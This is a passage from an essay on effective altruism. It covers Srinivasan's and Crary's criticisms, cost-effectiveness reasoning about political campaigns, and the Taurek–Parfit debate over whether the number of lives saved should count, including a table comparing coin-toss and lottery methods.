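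Singer and others reply that political work produces results too, so effective altruists should count it. MacAskill did this for an Oxford student who was thinking of standing for Parliament. He put her chance of success at one in 30, based on the record of similar students, and valued the attempt at £8 million. If all the value came from winning, a seat would have to be worth £240 million. The principle does not favour moderate politics either. Srinivasan observes that Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*, which makes Engels an early example of earning to give.

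Cost-effectiveness calculations become less informative as projects become more ambitious. Suppose $1 million would pay for a campaign that might win a law saving 5,000 lives. The same money would save about 230 people if spent on bed nets, so the campaign is better if its chance of success is above 4.6%. Nobody can tell a 4% chance from a 6% chance in politics. Srinivasan concludes that in such cases effective altruists have to rely on judgement like everyone else, and she seems right. But the criticism that effective altruists leave institutions alone is now too strong, since their money has supported housing reform and efforts to get lead out of paint.

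Crary thinks counting more things would not help, because effective altruists approach morality from the wrong standpoint. They try to be impartial by standing back from their own ties and reactions, as if from the point of view of the universe. Following the mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, Crary argues that values are part of the social world and that only people with a developed sensitivity can see them. For example, a visitor who knew nothing of a town's history might record a remark word for word and miss that it was humiliating. On this view, a detached observer sees less than an involved one and is no fairer.

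Crary argues that kindness is one virtue among others and that justice sometimes comes first, for example when someone repays a debt although a stranger needs the money more. A utilitarian might say that repaying the debt was right but produced a worse result. Crary denies that the result was worse in any sense that matters, because there is no total of good independent of morality by which to judge it. If she is right, nobody can do "the most good", and charity rankings don't measure it.

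This is the deepest objection to the movement, and it does show how much a metric can leave out. But people who rely on close involvement can overlook those they aren't close to. For most of history, people's moral sensitivity served their own families and nations well but left out distant strangers, and the impartial view developed partly to correct this. Crary also relies on predictions about results. She concedes that reforms can reduce animals' pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but fears that they could also prolong it. Whether that fear is justified depends on what the reforms cause. She might answer that experienced campaigners judge this better than an evaluator does, and sometimes they will, but they too would be comparing outcomes.

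In remarks for *Open to Debate* (2024), Crary argued that the movement should be abandoned, partly because it spends vast sums and shapes policy with little accountability. That complaint is easier to accept than her theory of value, and it applies to any very large foundation, whether or not its staff calculate how to do the most good.

### Whether the numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek questioned the most basic step in the calculation, counting the people who would be saved. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek thought nobody has a duty to, because each of the six would lose only one life and nobody would suffer five deaths. He would have tossed a coin to give everyone the same chance.

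Later philosophers suggested a lottery in which David's chance is one in six.

| Method | Chance that David lives | Chance that the five live | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by numbers | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |
| Always save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 |

Derek Parfit replied to Taurek in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that saving the larger group does not treat David as less important: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Adding people to the group one at a time shows the strength of his reply. If David faced one other person, a coin toss would be fair. If a second person then joined the other side and the choice was still made by a coin toss, her presence would have made no difference, and she could reasonably complain that nobody had counted her life.

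Parfit's argument concerns people who all stand to lose the same thing, so it doesn't support the view that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death. Many philosophers accept that numbers count when the harms are similar but deny that trivial harms can add up to outweigh a death. This position fits most of GiveWell's work, which compares deaths with deaths, better than it fits comparisons between deaths and small gains in income.

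It is also a reply to people who would rather not compare at all. A donor who gives to the first charity she hears of has still decided that some people will go without help, usually people far away whom she never sees. Taurek would at least give them a fair chance, while someone who refuses to think about the numbers gives them neither that nor a reason.

Strict utilitarians have to answer all of Williams's objections, because they think calculation should decide every choice. An effective altruist who keeps moral constraints, and who calculates only how to use money she has already set aside for strangers, can accept what he said about George and about the man and his wife. But Chang's argument, cluelessness and Crary's criticism still apply to any claim that she has found the single best use of that money.

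She can meet these objections by claiming less for her calculations. Estimates like GiveWell's are good evidence that bed nets prevent many more deaths than most things she could buy for strangers, and she would need a strong reason to ignore that. But she cannot work out from them how much of her income to give, how to weigh a child's death against an older person's, or whether to spend her evenings on a political campaign.
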